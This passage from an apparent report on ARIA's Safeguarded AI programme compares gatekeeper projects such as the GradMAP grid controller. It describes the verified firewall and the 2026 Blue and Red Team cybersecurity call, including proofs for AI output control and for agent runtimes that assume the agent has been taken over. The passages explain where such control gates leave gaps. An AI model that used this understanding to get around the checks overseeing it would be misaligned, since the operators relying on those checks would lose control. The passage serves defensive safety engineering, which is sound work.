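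GradMAP has a physical world model and a clear specification (S3), but its safety evidence comes from simulated tests, not from a verifier. The comparison also falls short of ARIA's standard because it benchmarks GradMAP only against methods that don't represent how grid operators work today. Zhou and colleagues included a simple baseline to check that the neural networks had learned something useful, and GradMAP had the lowest costs of the learning methods they compared.

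Adding a gate would be awkward because no part of the system receives all 1,000 decisions before the devices act on them. Engineers could instead give each home its own limit. If 100 homes may each export at most 3 kilowatts, together they can never export more than 300 kilowatts, and a proof that the wires can carry this would cover every combination of decisions. The limits would have to allow for all 100 homes exporting at once, which seldom happens, so some of GradMAP's savings would probably be lost.

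SAGEflex's other listed output uses reinforcement learning to quickly reduce the power AI data centres draw when the grid's frequency needs support. The project also planned to make its software work with ARIA's gatekeeper, but ARIA has since cancelled the award for the machine-learning part of that workflow.

The four projects compare with the definition as follows:

| Project | World model | Specification | Proved guarantee | Comparison with current practice |
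|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS (drug supplies) | Library of supply-chain models | Aims: lower costs, more drugs on time | None reported | None reported |
| SAFER-ADS (driving) | Planned simulations | Planned, within a safety case | None reported | None reported |
| BPAI (business processes) | Planned probabilistic models | Planned safety benchmarks | Planned, with PRISM | None reported |
| SAGEflex (power grid) | Physical model of a test network | Voltage limits and end-of-day battery and temperature levels | None reported | Simple baseline only |

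### The verified firewall

Dalrymple's firewall idea offered a quicker route to a demonstration. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple gave two reasons for moving towards information technology: AI might change society sooner than the programme had assumed, and developers get feedback on software much faster than on physical systems. AI systems were also starting to carry out long research tasks by themselves, so people needed tools to oversee that work.

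The firewall would protect connections between two fixed points, such as a control room and a substation. A natural specification is that a message gets through only if it is well formed and comes from an authorised sender. Operators could put the firewall in front of old equipment without rewriting the equipment's software, which matters for systems that can't be switched off for long.

Such a proof would not rule out harmful commands that are valid. If an attacker stole an engineer's credentials and sent a valid command to disconnect half a city, a correct firewall would let it through, because the message meets its specification. To block it, the firewall would need a model of the grid and a way to calculate what the command would do. It would then be a gatekeeper, with all the difficulties of building and auditing a world model.

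### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA's May 2026 call widened the firewall idea to any software component whose failure would put many other systems at risk. It offered £20 million in two tracks. Three to six Blue Teams would each get £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build components and prove their security properties, using AI for work that would otherwise be impractical. One independent Red Team would get £2 million to £3 million to attack everything the Blue Teams built.

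This reversed an earlier decision. In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of its applications call because experts already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA also described verified software as a simplified version of the gatekeeper workflow because the world model is only implicit in the specification. A Blue Team can therefore succeed fully without testing an explicit world model, the part of the framework that critics doubt most.

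ARIA's new argument is that attackers have an advantage only because of how people build software today. A defender has to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. But a network attack works by making code do something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out all unintended behaviour would leave attackers nothing to exploit. In the call, ARIA limits this claim to "pure cyber", which excludes deceiving staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place. The argument also assumes that the specification covers everything an attacker could exploit. ARIA acknowledges that it may not, which is why there is a Red Team.

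Work runs in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, the Blue Teams build and verify a component against a stated specification and a description of the attacker. The Red Team can watch.
2. For one week, the Red Team attacks each component and reports what it tried and what worked.
3. For one week, the Blue Teams study the reports and agree a new target with ARIA.

About seven sprints fit into a year and a quarter. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its targets as AI improves, but a week is a short time for an attack, especially as the Red Team has to handle three to five Blue Teams at once. The HACMS testers had six weeks. But the AI agent that attacked lean-zip found two faults in less than a day, so a Red Team with good AI tools may achieve more in a week than people once could in six.

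ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for missing assumptions. The call gives six examples of suitable targets:

| Component | What the proof would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for WireGuard networks, which connect devices through encrypted tunnels | Only authorised devices can find and reach the ones they are allowed to, even after keys or rules change | Faults in the tunnels, and mistakes in issuing identities |
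| SSH server, for logging in to remote computers | No input can corrupt memory or open a session without a valid login | Faults in the cryptography or operating system |
| TLS 1.3 server, for secure web connections | Connections follow the published standard, and attackers can't force weaker settings | Faults in the cryptography, hardware or operating system |
| Output control for AI models | Every output passes through every required check | Whether the checks give the right answers |
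| Proof-checking kernel | The kernel accepts only theorems that follow from its axioms | Whether a theorem means what its author intended |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has permission for | Whether the permissions are sensible |

The WireGuard example is closest to Dalrymple's firewall. If someone steals a maintenance engineer's laptop and the operator cancels its access, the proof should show that no later sequence of events lets the laptop regain access.

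The two AI examples would supply useful parts of a gatekeeper. Output control makes sure that nothing the AI produces can bypass the checks. The runtime for agents is designed on the assumption that an attacker may have taken over the agent. An agent with permission to read a calendar but not to send email couldn't email the calendar to anyone, whatever instructions it received. But if it also had permission to edit the calendar, it could delete every appointment. To judge whether a permitted action is harmful, the system would need a world model and a verifier, and neither example includes them.

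ARIA's criteria for success cover the realism of the threat model, the strength of the proof, resistance to attack, performance and the likelihood of adoption. They don't require a team to show that its component does better than the one operators use now. That comparison should be fairly easy to add, because the Red Team could attack the existing software for as long as it attacks the new component.

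ARIA's eight awards slightly exceeded the call's plan, with £2 million more in funding and at least one extra project. Projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so a team that began on time would have faced its first attack in mid-October. On its funding page in November, ARIA still promised to announce the successful teams in the coming months and gave no results from the Red Team. It was also still accepting Blue Team applications, in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the call, *ARIA*, gave the latest deadline as 31 October, so teams from that batch will have even less time before the programme ends.

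### Precedents outside ARIA

The best precedent for a gatekeeper in aviation is the HACMS geofence, which withstood malware in a flying helicopter. None of ARIA's application projects has faced a test like that. But the geofence controlled conventional software, so nobody had to predict what a learned system would do. It also came without a bound on the probability of harm.

The benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control combine neural controllers with a model, a specification and a verifier. But the proofs about these controllers cover only a few seconds of operation and assume no random events, and neither benchmark compares a product with the systems pilots or drivers use now.

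Many AI products already have some kind of gate. ARIA's cybersecurity call mentions NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, which pass a model's outputs through a series of checks. Companies can use these tools with today's chatbots, but there is no proof that outputs can't get around the checks. A filter that screens for dangerous text also has no world model for calculating the chance that someone will be harmed.

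None of these systems meets the definition and, judging by their reported results, neither do ARIA's application projects. The gatekeeper workflow as a whole had no grade at the end of 2025 and has none in December 2026, although some of its parts are at the prototype grade or higher. ARIA still describes a demonstration as a goal.

The power grid may be the easiest place to start, since SAGEflex already has a simulator, a specification and a trained controller. Zhou and colleagues also tested GradMAP on a network with only ten homes. Building a verifier for ten small neural networks is much more realistic than building one for 1,000. Researchers could then compare the result with the method a local grid operator uses today.
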